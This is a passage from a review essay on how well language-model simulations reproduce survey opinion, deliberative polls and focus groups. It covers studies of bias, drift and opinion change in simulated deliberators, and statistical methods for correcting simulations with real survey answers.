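Other similarities between models and people are only apparent. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. The models generally did not show human biases. Post-training made them less sensitive to changes that sway people and more sensitive to changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. So when a change in wording shifts a model's answers in the same direction as people's, a misspelling might have shifted them just as far.

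The same paper describes a test by Braun with nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, but the models in Braun's test leaned towards "no" in English. The paper's own results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model.

Models' answers can also change too little when the meaning of a prompt changes. Cummins cites an experiment in which researchers changed the meaning of moral scenarios by altering only a few words. People judged the two versions differently, while the models rated them nearly the same.

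Reordering the facts in a persona prompt has no equivalent in a survey of people. A woman's opinion of police spending does not depend on whether an interviewer records her age before her political party.

### Finding the result one wants

Cummins combined nine models with different temperatures or amounts of reasoning, three levels of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions among prompts. This gave 252 set-ups, most of them easy to defend. The estimated correlation between the questionnaires on belief in a just world and racial preference ranged from -0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the set-up, a researcher could have argued that people who believe the world is just have more racial preference, less of it, or about the same.

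The human figure of 0.26 is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed the human figure by 0.26. So the average set-up was about as good as a survey of some 42 people, which is respectable given how little simulations cost. But results varied just as widely among set-ups with the temperature at zero, so randomness in the answers can't explain most of the variation. The choice of set-up also matters for published work. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 reproduce the links between Americans' characteristics and opinions. When Cummins repeated this test with 66 set-ups, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original simulation.

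Researchers can easily use this freedom to get the answer they want. Suppose true support for a policy is 45%, and estimates from defensible set-ups are scattered around this figure with a standard deviation of five points. A single set-up then has about a 16% chance of showing a majority in favour. If someone tries ten independent set-ups, the chance that at least one shows a majority is about 82%.

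A researcher can bias the results without being dishonest. They might keep adjusting a prompt until the answers look sensible, without noticing that "sensible" means "what I expected". A simulated deliberation offers even more choices, such as who speaks first and how often each side restates its position. A company that wanted its simulated users to approve a policy could try many setups to get that result.

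### Safeguards

Some remedies deal with a single source of error. *QSTN* (2025) presents software that automatically rewords questions and reverses or shuffles the order of questions and answer options. Averaging over the versions keeps one arbitrary order from determining the result, but if the model was mostly responding to the order, the average won't reflect much opinion. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* offers a statistical test of whether simulated people really prefer one of two options or only seem to because of the prompt's wording. A simulated preference that passes the test is stable, but real people may still prefer the other option.

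Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulation is for, which human data to compare it with and what counts as a good match, ideally in a public plan. This prevents them from choosing a set-up after seeing its result, provided they haven't already tried it privately. Private trials are a bigger worry here than in ordinary polling because fifty practice simulations cost far less than fifty practice surveys. Researchers could also commit to a bad set-up in a public plan.

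Researchers can also run many reasonable set-ups and publish all the results, from lowest to highest, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on one lucky combination. Somebody still has to decide which set-ups are reasonable. Agreement among set-ups is also weak evidence of accuracy, since different models can err in the same direction, as Gemini and GPT-5-mini did on 12 of the 15 questions that Suchecki and Florès asked.

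The most direct check is to choose the set-up using half of the human data and test it on the other half. When Cummins did this with the two questionnaires, the set-up that best matched the first half gave a correlation of 0.169, against 0.165 for the real people. In the second half, it gave -0.02, against 0.357 for the real people. On the political survey, which had 500 participants instead of 85, the chosen set-up's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

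A set-up that passes this check may still fail on another subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo with a high temperature and full demographic detail did best on the political survey but was in the bottom third on the two questionnaires. A careful user would therefore need new human data for each new kind of question, and Cummins asks why that user wouldn't put the effort into surveying people instead.

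## Do simulated deliberators change their minds as real people do?

A survey needs only one answer from each simulated person, but a simulated deliberation must also reproduce how that answer changes after the person hears from others. In real deliberative polls, participants learn facts about the subject and change their views, and according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), opposing camps can move closer together on complicated policy questions. Simulated deliberators often change their answers too, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with what the other participants say.

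### Drift towards the model's own view

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They used GPT-3.5 to write life stories for 40 debaters from each party and then to generate their dialogue. A third speaker was told only "You are an American", so its answers showed the model's leaning without a detailed persona. During the debate, all three repeatedly rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, without seeing each other's ratings.

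The third speaker's ratings hardly moved, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards that speaker's. If the third speaker leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most. The partisans' ratings still drifted when the researchers removed the third speaker. Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate as they talked, whereas real people who agree with each other tend to become more extreme.

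To check whether the model's own leaning was the cause, the researchers changed that leaning by fine-tuning another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers written from one party's point of view. The debaters kept their life stories but now drifted towards the new leaning.

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had already found that simulated people tended to agree on accurate beliefs in line with the scientific consensus. This made them a poor tool for studying why some people reject the evidence on climate change. They split into groups with different opinions only after the researchers prompted them to favour information that fitted their existing views.

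Language models differ in how strongly their built-in biases shape their opinions during deliberation. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted standard mathematical models of opinion change to groups of communicating language models. Adding a term for built-in bias improved the predictions more than any other change. Bias almost entirely governed Llama 3.1's opinions, while Qwen3 responded most to its neighbours.

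These studies mostly compared simulations with general theories of how people behave. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared simulations with human discussions they had collected. They put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each participant chatted for a few minutes with each of the other three in turn, and gave a private opinion before and after. When digital twins of the participants held the same discussions, their opinions converged more strongly than the people's. Fine-tuning three small models on recorded human discussions reduced the extra convergence, which is mildly encouraging for Leike's plan to train simulated mini-publics on recordings. But the fine-tuned twins still didn't change their opinions quite as people did.

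### A debate with nobody else in the room

If simulated deliberators change their minds because of the model's own leaning, they should do so even when they hear from no one else. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They argue that members of a simulated public must start with the opinions of the population they represent, and that what they hear from each other must affect their final opinions.

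They checked the first condition with an ordinary silicon sample. Six models answered eight policy questions, each offering two positions, in the roles of 640 Koreans with written life stories. The researchers then compared the answers with two national surveys. With the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, simulated support for a position differed from the survey results by 29 percentage points in the average demographic group. Nearly all the simulated Koreans preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents.

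When a survey found that one group favoured a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and produced a tie in 10. Guessing would have done about as well. Prompts with the life stories gave almost the same average error as a prompt with only a few demographic facts. Simulated people were also much more alike than real ones. Two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second priorities 4% to 8% of the time on the questions tested, compared with 46% to 47% for two simulated ones.

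To test the second condition, the researchers put the simulated Koreans into rooms of six, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every deliberator read the discussion so far and added two to four sentences. Before the debate and after every round, each deliberator also answered the survey question privately, outside the transcript.

Between 41% and 50% of the deliberators changed sides, depending on the model, and most rooms ended with a clear majority. But between 39% and 44% also changed sides in a control called a sealed monologue, in which each deliberator saw only its own earlier contributions. This suggests that most of the changes did not depend on persuasion by other deliberators.

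The table compares the results for GPT-6 Sol. Every room started with 50% on each side. The question on flexible working is left out because there were too few simulated people on one side to fill a balanced room.

| Position | Korean public | Simulated survey | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before growth | 68% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Use penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 42% | 33% |
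| Prepare for floods and heat before expanding renewables | 70% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Expand childcare support before improving the curriculum | 58% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Give families tax benefits before cash | 56% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Ease income limits on housing loans before reserving more homes for young families | 53% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

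Discussion made a noticeable difference only on penalties, the one question on which the simulated survey was fairly evenly divided. In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half a person per room. Discussion did have some effect on individual rooms. With GPT-6 Sol, the gap between a room's discussion and monologue results was about a third of a person larger than the gap between two runs of the same monologue. But most majorities formed without any exchange.

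The group's initial opinions also made surprisingly little difference. On six of the seven questions, groups simulated by GPT-6 Sol reached similar final positions whether they had started evenly split or unanimous for either side. With GPT-6 Luna, a sister model, groups in which all six deliberators initially preferred a better school curriculum ended with all six preferring more childcare support.

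GPT-6 Sol changed 16% of its answers when asked the survey question again with no speeches in between, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. The shift therefore seems to depend on the deliberators' own speeches. The speech prompt included the persona and both positions but not the side the persona had chosen in the survey, so the model could write a speech for the position it usually favours, and its next survey answer would follow the speech. Jang and colleagues did not establish that this causes the shift, but it fits what happened when they told the deliberators which side they were on.

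### One line in the prompt

Most of the switching stopped when the researchers added one line to the first prompt naming the side the deliberator supported. With GPT-6 Sol, the share who changed sides fell from 48% to zero. The share fell in the other five models too, though 27% of Claude Haiku 5.5's deliberators still switched in the version where the researchers assigned the sides.

In another test, simulated deliberators began by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched. When the researchers hid each deliberator's own speeches from it before asking for its private answer, 47% ended on the other side. Hiding an ally's speeches had no effect. The deliberators' own speeches evidently kept them on their assigned side, while other deliberators' speeches had little influence.

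Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that committees of two or three newer models without personas also rarely changed their answers when they debated 50 opinion questions. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their initial one in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The initial answers stayed in the prompt throughout the debate, so they may have worked like the reminders in the Korean experiment.

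A researcher can therefore make half of a simulated public change sides by leaving out one line that reminds them of their initial opinions, or almost none of it by including that line. Either version is defensible, because real participants remember their initial opinions but are free to abandon them. However, a reminder doesn't always prevent opinions from shifting too much. The twins in *DEBATE* had their initial opinions in the prompt and still converged more than they should have.

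### Why the transcripts looked good

A reader of the Korean debates would probably not have suspected any of this, because the deliberators gave reasons, answered each other politely and mentioned the common good. Jang and colleagues had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the transcripts on measures that political scientists use for real debates: how fully a speaker justifies a position, whether the speaker appeals to the common good, and how respectful the speaker is. The models also scored reciprocity, which is whether a speaker responds to a specific earlier point. With GPT-6 Sol, average reciprocity rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the end, about three quarters of the deliberators had given reasons for both sides.

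The sealed monologues scored slightly higher than the debates on justification, common good and respect. Rooms where the prompt fixed the deliberators' positions, so that none changed sides, also outscored a normal debate on almost every measure. They averaged 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 in rooms where deliberators changed sides.

The scores describe only the wording of each contribution. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether one person's words changed another's opinion without knowing what the second person would have thought otherwise. A model can write "You make a good point about costs, but" before an argument it would have produced anyway. In human debates, courtesy and direct replies are at least some evidence that people are listening. They are much weaker evidence in text from a chatbot trained to be polite.

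The scores are also rough. Two of the researchers rated a sample of the contributions themselves, and their agreement on the quality of justification was only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 Sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while the two outside models gave them 1.95.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

The Korean national surveys measure people's initial opinions, but not how real Koreans would have responded to a debate. Jang and colleagues therefore used a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Supporters pointed out that 1.6 trillion won had already been spent on the project, while opponents noted that about 3.8 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site.

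The organizers had released individual records from the first survey. The researchers chose 498 of these to match the real panel's sex, age and initial opinions. Each simulated deliberator received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion of the reactors. The deliberators answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six.

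The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
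| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel favoured finishing the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting them. The models also gave different figures for the public's initial support. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen were close to the panel after the reading stage, but only because their simulated support had fallen while the panel's rose. Both then moved well away from it during the debate. As in the other experiment, the discussions and monologues gave similar results, at most nine points apart.

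Weeks of study and discussion evidently helped many members of the real panel make up their minds, while the balance between the two sides stayed roughly the same. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57% of all members, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. When the researchers offered the simulated deliberators an undecided option, GPT-6 Luna started with 67% undecided and GPT-6 Sol with 11%, and both ended with none.

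The models were fairly good at identifying which of two groups was more supportive. When the groups differed by more than five points in the real survey, the models picked the right one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This is much better than they did on the eight policy questions, perhaps because views on nuclear power followed party lines and the profiles included party affiliation. But their estimates for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

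All six models correctly named the winning side when the researchers asked them directly, so their simulated answers could have drawn on the real outcome. That doesn't seem to have helped them match the real panel. Renaming the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2" brought no model more than two points closer to the panel and moved three further away.

Telling each deliberator how its real counterpart had initially answered brought the final results closer to the real result, with between 43% and 54% in favour of resuming. This improvement came mostly from the real survey answers rather than the simulated discussion, because the deliberators adopted the side named in the prompt. Among those whose answers after reading the summaries conflicted with that side, 88% to 100% ended up on it.

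The researchers also tested how much the source of an argument mattered. Each deliberator saw a statement opposing its current position, with one of four labels. With GPT-6 Sol, 93% switched sides when the statement was labelled as the deliberator's own, 75% when no source was named, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, the same argument was less persuasive when attributed to another participant than when no source was named. Real people may also discount what strangers tell them, and there are no human figures for this test. But the result helps explain why removing the other participants made so little difference.

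The simulated event offered much less information and discussion than the real one. The panel's final session lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions to the experts and moderated discussion. The simulated deliberators had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke three times. A longer event with new facts might give participants more reason to respond to each other. But the difference between the events can't explain the errors in the first survey, which came before any information or discussion.

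Jang and colleagues list other limits. The debates covered only three areas of Korean policy, and the reactor profiles contained just five facts about each person. They couldn't compare individual changes of mind, because the organizers never released individual records from the later surveys. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and adding such reasoning was the change that helped most in Verasight's simulated polls. A stronger model with more time to reason might do better, but someone would have to repeat the sealed-monologue test to find out.

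### Simulated focus groups

Some uses of simulated discussion don't require a correct final vote. A focus group, for example, brings together perhaps six to ten people to talk about a product, a policy or a campaign, mainly so the organizer can hear their reasons and the words they use. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) examine whether political parties could simulate such groups. Real groups can take weeks to organize, and they tend to attract people with free time, such as students and retirees. Confident speakers can also dominate them.

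The simulated participants can be digital twins of real voters, members of an artificial population that matches the electorate's statistics, or invented characters. A single request to a chatbot can produce the conversation, as in Rountree and Gastil's essay. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this with ChatGPT in *Focus Agent*, but they were disappointed by the length and content of the results, so they built a more elaborate system.

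In their system, one model acts as moderator and divides the session into stages, each with a topic and a time limit. A hundred words count as a minute. Before each turn, the model rates each participant's engagement, and the most engaged one speaks. If nobody is engaged enough, the moderator asks a new question. The moderator also invites quiet participants to speak, and it summarizes each stage so the model doesn't lose track of earlier points.

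Zhang and colleagues compared their simulations with five human groups, 23 people in all, who discussed screen time and mental wellbeing. The simulated participants were based on short introductions that the real ones had recorded. The researchers identified 39 distinct points in the human discussions and 47 in the simulated ones. The simulations covered most of what people had said and added a few ideas, such as volunteering online.

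However, the simulated groups repeated each other more than the human groups did. After several sessions, further simulated groups added no new points, while further human groups still did. This can mislead researchers, who often stop holding focus groups when another session would add nothing new. With simulated participants, a lack of new points may only reflect the model's limits.

The comparison was small, and ChatGPT has improved greatly since. Screen time is also an easy subject because almost everyone has something to say about it. An AI moderator ran the human sessions and kept repeating its questions, which may have limited what people contributed. The researchers also had to reconstruct one of the five discussions from notes.

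### Can a simulation list the arguments?

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments and perspectives for people to consider. Even a simulation that puts opposition to a policy at 5% when it is really 40% might represent the opponents' reasons well. But the Korean surveys recorded opinions rather than arguments, so the researchers couldn't test the idea.

There is little other evidence, because most simulation studies use multiple-choice questions. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked at 53 studies and found that only 11 included any free text. They argue that free text could reveal minority views and concerns that a researcher would not think to offer as options.

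The most direct test so far had mixed results. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,039 short essays by people who had contributed to 195 debates in the *New York Times*, asked five leading models the same questions without personas, and compared the main argument of each essay. It found that 65.3% of the human essays made an argument that no other essay in the comparison shared, compared with only 3.4% of the models' usual answers.

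One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated arguments for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same point, but the others' arguments varied widely. One argued that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and have little to do with neurosis.

The models did much better when the researchers asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model then found about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together found 73.9%. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. The same pattern appeared in recent *Boston Review* forums, some of which were too new to be in the models' training data, so memory of the old debates doesn't explain it.

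Finding nearly all the common arguments is useful, and a person preparing a briefing paper might not do as well alone. The human essays also set a high standard, because the newspaper invited the writers and presumably wanted a range of views. However, roughly half of the models' varied arguments matched nothing a human writer had said. Some of these may be good points the writers missed, but others may be arguments nobody would seriously make, and the list doesn't show which are which.

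Comments from ordinary citizens and interest groups are a better test of what a deliberation might bring out. Before American federal agencies adopt a regulation, they usually publish a draft and invite public comment. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) had models comment on 558 of these drafts and compared the results with 43,371 claims from real comments.

Without personas, the models made between 27% and 40% of the points that people had made. GPT-5 made 38%, or 60% when it wrote as seven kinds of commenter, such as an industry representative or a labour union. Most of the improvement across the models came from writing several times as many claims. Only about a fifth of GPT-5's claims matched a human one, with or without personas, so its longer list also contained many more points that no real commenter had made.

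The missing arguments were not a random selection. The comparison below is for GPT-5-mini.

| Share of claims | Real commenters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Based on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Based on values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| About procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Opposed to the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The models tended to suggest amendments, while real commenters were much more willing to reject a proposal. About three quarters of labour unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims, and most of the models agreed with unions less than with any other group. Instructing the models to argue like labour advocates didn't remove the gap.

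Listing arguments is easier than predicting opinions, but the same weaknesses affect both. A model that makes a silicon sample too moderate will also tend to leave out the reasons of people who reject a policy completely. It is particularly likely to miss what people know from their own jobs or neighbourhoods, and that knowledge is a major reason to invite ordinary people to a deliberation.

It is also unclear whether simulated citizens need to talk to each other to produce a list of arguments. In the Korean debates, deliberators had given an average of 2.3 distinct reasons after one speech and 4.1 after three, but this may simply be because they had spoken more. Kim and colleagues found most of the human arguments with the much simpler method of asking several models for variety.

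### When is a simulated group enough?

Novelli and colleagues propose rules to help political parties decide how to use AI in focus groups. Under these rules, a party first asks what it wants to learn. If it wants to see how voters work out their views together, perhaps by adopting each other's language or discovering a shared grievance, it needs a real focus group. AI may help to plan or analyse the session, but it can't replace the participants, even when little is at stake.

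If the party only wants to compare options, such as versions of a slogan, the answer depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how closely the simulation is tied to real data.

| Use of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Private brainstorming and rough shortlists | Made-up personas, or preferably personas based on voter data |
| Limited decisions that the party can reverse, such as where to send staff | Simulations based on voter data, with corrections from real people |
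| Expensive or far-reaching decisions, such as paid advertising | Simulations corrected by real people to choose what to test, then evidence from real voters before launch |

In one example, a party has three messages for swing voters. It first tests them on simulated voters based on past surveys, and one message attracts little interest. The remaining choice of message will affect spending, so the party holds three sessions with real swing voters before investing in one.

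The rules are sensible, but they come from argument and published evidence on simulations, and nobody has shown that parties make better decisions by following them. They also depend on simulations becoming more trustworthy as researchers tie them more closely to real people. The reactor experiment casts doubt on that, because its deliberators were based on real respondents' records and still ended on the wrong side. Even if a party uses a simulation just to shortlist messages, it would do well to include a rejected message when it tests the shortlist on real voters. Otherwise it won't find out whether the simulation is discarding good ideas.

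Novelli and colleagues point out that factions within a party could keep running simulations until one supports their position, although real focus groups can also be used selectively.

They also worry that campaign staff will eventually lose the ability to run and interpret real groups. It takes practice to distinguish polite agreement from enthusiasm, or to notice when a silence is significant, and a party can't rebuild that skill in the middle of an election. They accept that the balance may be different for a party that has never been able to afford focus groups, because a cheap simulation might be better than no qualitative research.

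## Can answers from real people correct a simulation, and how far does the correction reach?

Researchers can use some answers from real people to correct a simulation in two ways. They can train the model on the answers to improve its predictions, or leave the model unchanged and subtract its measured error from the result. Both methods help estimate current opinion, although the savings are smaller than sellers of simulated respondents might hope.

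### Training on survey answers

The text that models learn from rarely describes a group of people and also gives the share who chose each answer to a question. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues trained models on this kind of data in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), using 3,229 questions from a Pew Research Center panel and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as people living in the South. Given a group and a question, the model assigns a probability to each answer. If 30% of Southerners chose "somewhat likely" and the model gives that answer 10%, training raises the probability. This penalizes a model that gives every Southerner the most popular answer, so the training directly discourages flattening.

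The researchers measured the distance between predicted and real answers, giving more weight to mistakes that were further off on the scale. For example, confusing "very likely" with "very unlikely" counts as a larger error than confusing it with "somewhat likely". The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, on questions it had not been trained on. Lower scores are better.

| Source of the predictions | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
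|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Prompting alone took the model about a quarter of the way from equal shares to the accuracy of a real sample, and training took it roughly 60% of the way. That is a large improvement, especially because a different organization runs the General Social Survey.

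*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports a similar benefit across countries. But the trained models remained weak on new questions, and their predictions still varied less than people's answers. Users also can't tell from a trained model alone how wrong it will be about the next question.

### Correcting the estimate

To find out, the user has to ask some people. The usual name for the second repair is prediction-powered inference, and sociologists also know it as the "mixed subjects" design. A researcher surveys a random sample of real people, simulates the same people, and compares the two sets of answers:

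corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer) among the people actually asked

Suppose a simulation of the whole population puts support for a policy at 70%. In a real survey of 400 people, 58% support the policy, but 71% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation overstates support among these people by 13 points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 70 − 13 = 57%.

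The survey alone would have given 58%. The simulation lowers this by one point because it suggests that the 400 people happened to be slightly more favourable than the population. The simulation's estimate of overall support has no effect, so the answer would still be 57% if the simulated figures had been 80% and 81%.

This is why a badly biased model can still be useful. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) trace the idea to a method that survey statisticians used long before language models. They say its main condition is that the people surveyed and the people simulated must represent the same population. If people who refuse to take surveys hold different views from those who respond, the formula does not correct for the difference. Researchers must also keep the answers they use for correction separate from those they use for training,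 or the model will look more accurate than it is.

### When the simulated answers add little

Two things determine the uncertainty that remains:

variance of the corrected estimate = (variance of simulated answers ÷ number simulated) + (variance of human minus simulated answers ÷ number of people asked)

Simulating more people shrinks the first part to almost nothing, if the researcher has descriptions of enough people, for example from census records. The second part shrinks only if the researcher interviews more real people or the simulated answers follow individual people's answers more closely.

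In the example, mismatches between individual simulated and real answers make the corrected estimate less accurate, but the average error of 13 points does not. The table shows the typical chance error of the corrected estimate at different rates of agreement, assuming a very large simulation.

| Simulated answer matches the person's | Typical chance error | Equivalent to a survey of |
|---|---|---|
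| No simulation, survey only | 2.5 points | 400 people |
| 85% of the time | 1.8 points | about 730 |
| 80% of the time | 2.1 points | about 530 |
| 70% of the time | 2.7 points | about 340 |
| 60% of the time | 3.1 points | about 250 |

If agreement is below about 74%, the researcher would do better to discard the simulation than to use it at full weight. The researcher can instead give it less weight by multiplying every simulated answer in the formula by a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected estimate is 35 + (58 − 35.5) = 57.5%. With a weight of 0, it is the survey's 58%.

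When the weight is well chosen, a survey of n people becomes about as precise as one of n ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the simulated answers account for. In Wei and Zhu's examples, an R² of 0.10 has the same effect as adding 11% more respondents, and an R² of 0.40 has the same effect as adding 67% more. A completely flattened simulation adds no precision. If every simulated person supports the policy, both simulated figures are 100% and the formula returns the survey result unchanged.

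In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction with 100 real answers to each of three questions, which asked how much people had eaten, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The uncorrected simulations missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A weighted correction reduced the errors to between 3% and 5%.

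The corrected results were close to those from the 100 people alone, because the average weights on the simulated answers were only about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05. The best combination of method and question was as precise as a survey of 114 people, and the average gain for each method was between 1% and 7%. Without the weights, the corrected estimates were on average considerably less precise than the 100 human answers alone.

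Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between the two repairs. On the diet survey, the error was smallest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction. A researcher who wants the best simulated people for follow-up questions should use all 1,000 for training, because correction changes only the final estimate, not the simulated answers.

For the same reason, one overall correction can leave caricature in place. In the diet survey, an overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups the researchers examined but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

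Wei and Zhu tried the method on a larger scale, with 83 questions from two big American surveys and more than three million census-type records. The best language-model predictions helped about as much as adding 3% more respondents, or roughly 100 interviews in the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 participants. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health.

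Language models have an advantage on new questions, which have no data from earlier survey rounds. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people's answers.

### How many interviews a simulation saves

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express the value of a simulation as a number of people. A simulation is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 20:

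worth in respondents = variance of one person's answer ÷ average squared error of the simulation

For a yes/no question on which 60% say yes, one person's answer has a variance of 0.24. If the simulation is typically off by 10 percentage points, its squared error is 0.01, so it is as accurate as the average answer of 24 randomly chosen respondents (0.24 / 24 = 0.01).

The researchers had 16 models estimate the percentage of a described population that would choose each answer. Simulating individual people was not consistently better. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and November 2026, after the models finished training, the models were worth 7 to 49. The newer polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth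 only 13 to 17 respondents on three sets of surveys covering populations less visible online, including the African and Latin American ones.

An earlier measure, from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), is based on how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the stated margin of error becomes misleading. Bang and colleagues calculated that a version of this measure would give roughly half as many respondents on the older surveys.

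A simulation adds the equivalent of a fixed number of respondents to a real survey, whatever the survey's size. Combined with the right weights, 50 interviews and a simulation worth 31 respondents are as good as 81 interviews. Adding the same simulation to a poll of 1,000 makes almost no difference. Some errors are also much larger than the averages suggest. The worst tenth of the questions produced half of the best model's squared error, and a user can't tell beforehand which questions those will be.

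Combining models helps very little because they tend to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best one. Real answers from the same survey help much more. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents with an ordinary prompt, 38.5 when the prompt included the real results of three other questions, and about 50 when it included results from half the survey.

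Estimates for groups such as women or young voters improved the most. On its own, the model estimated a group's answer as accurately as a survey of 27 group members would. When the prompt included the whole population's answer, its accuracy matched a survey of 163. The added answer helps because the model's error for a group resembles its error for the whole population, so knowing the population error helps correct the group estimate.

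When the researchers compared ways of spending a fixed budget, asking 50 people every question was still better than asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest. The first plan was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question, and the second was equivalent to having 72.

### Predicting a deliberation that nobody has held

To correct an estimate of opinion after deliberation, a researcher needs answers from people who have deliberated. One option is to hold a smaller deliberative poll and use a simulation to make up for the missing participants. But a gain of a few percent from the simulation would replace very few participants. Members of the same discussion group also influence one another, so their answers contain less independent information than the same number of separate interviews.

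Correcting the simulation's starting opinions is cheaper, but the same correction may not work for its final ones. In the Shin-Kori experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's first survey overstated support for finishing the reactors by 12.5 points. Subtracting that from its final result would have lowered it from 45.0% to 32.5%, further from the real panel's final 59.2%.

It would be far more valuable to use past deliberative polls to learn how a simulation errs, then correct it on a new topic without holding another event. Leike's simulated mini-publics depend on something like this. No published study seems to have trained or corrected a simulation on some deliberative polls and tested it on others, and the closest evidence is not encouraging.

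In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) simulated participants in America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought together 526 American voters in 2019. The simulated voters answered questions before and after reading balanced briefing material. Among the real participants, hostility towards supporters of the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the simulations it rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with three other models.

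Wali and Tayyab suggest holding a small deliberative poll on the subject, measuring how much more the simulated voters change than real people do, and scaling the simulated changes down to match. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, that would mean dividing by about 6.5. But when they replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility among Gemini's simulated voters still fell by 0.75. More than half of the change seen with the briefing could therefore have occurred without any relevant information, and scaling it down would not make it a response to the arguments.

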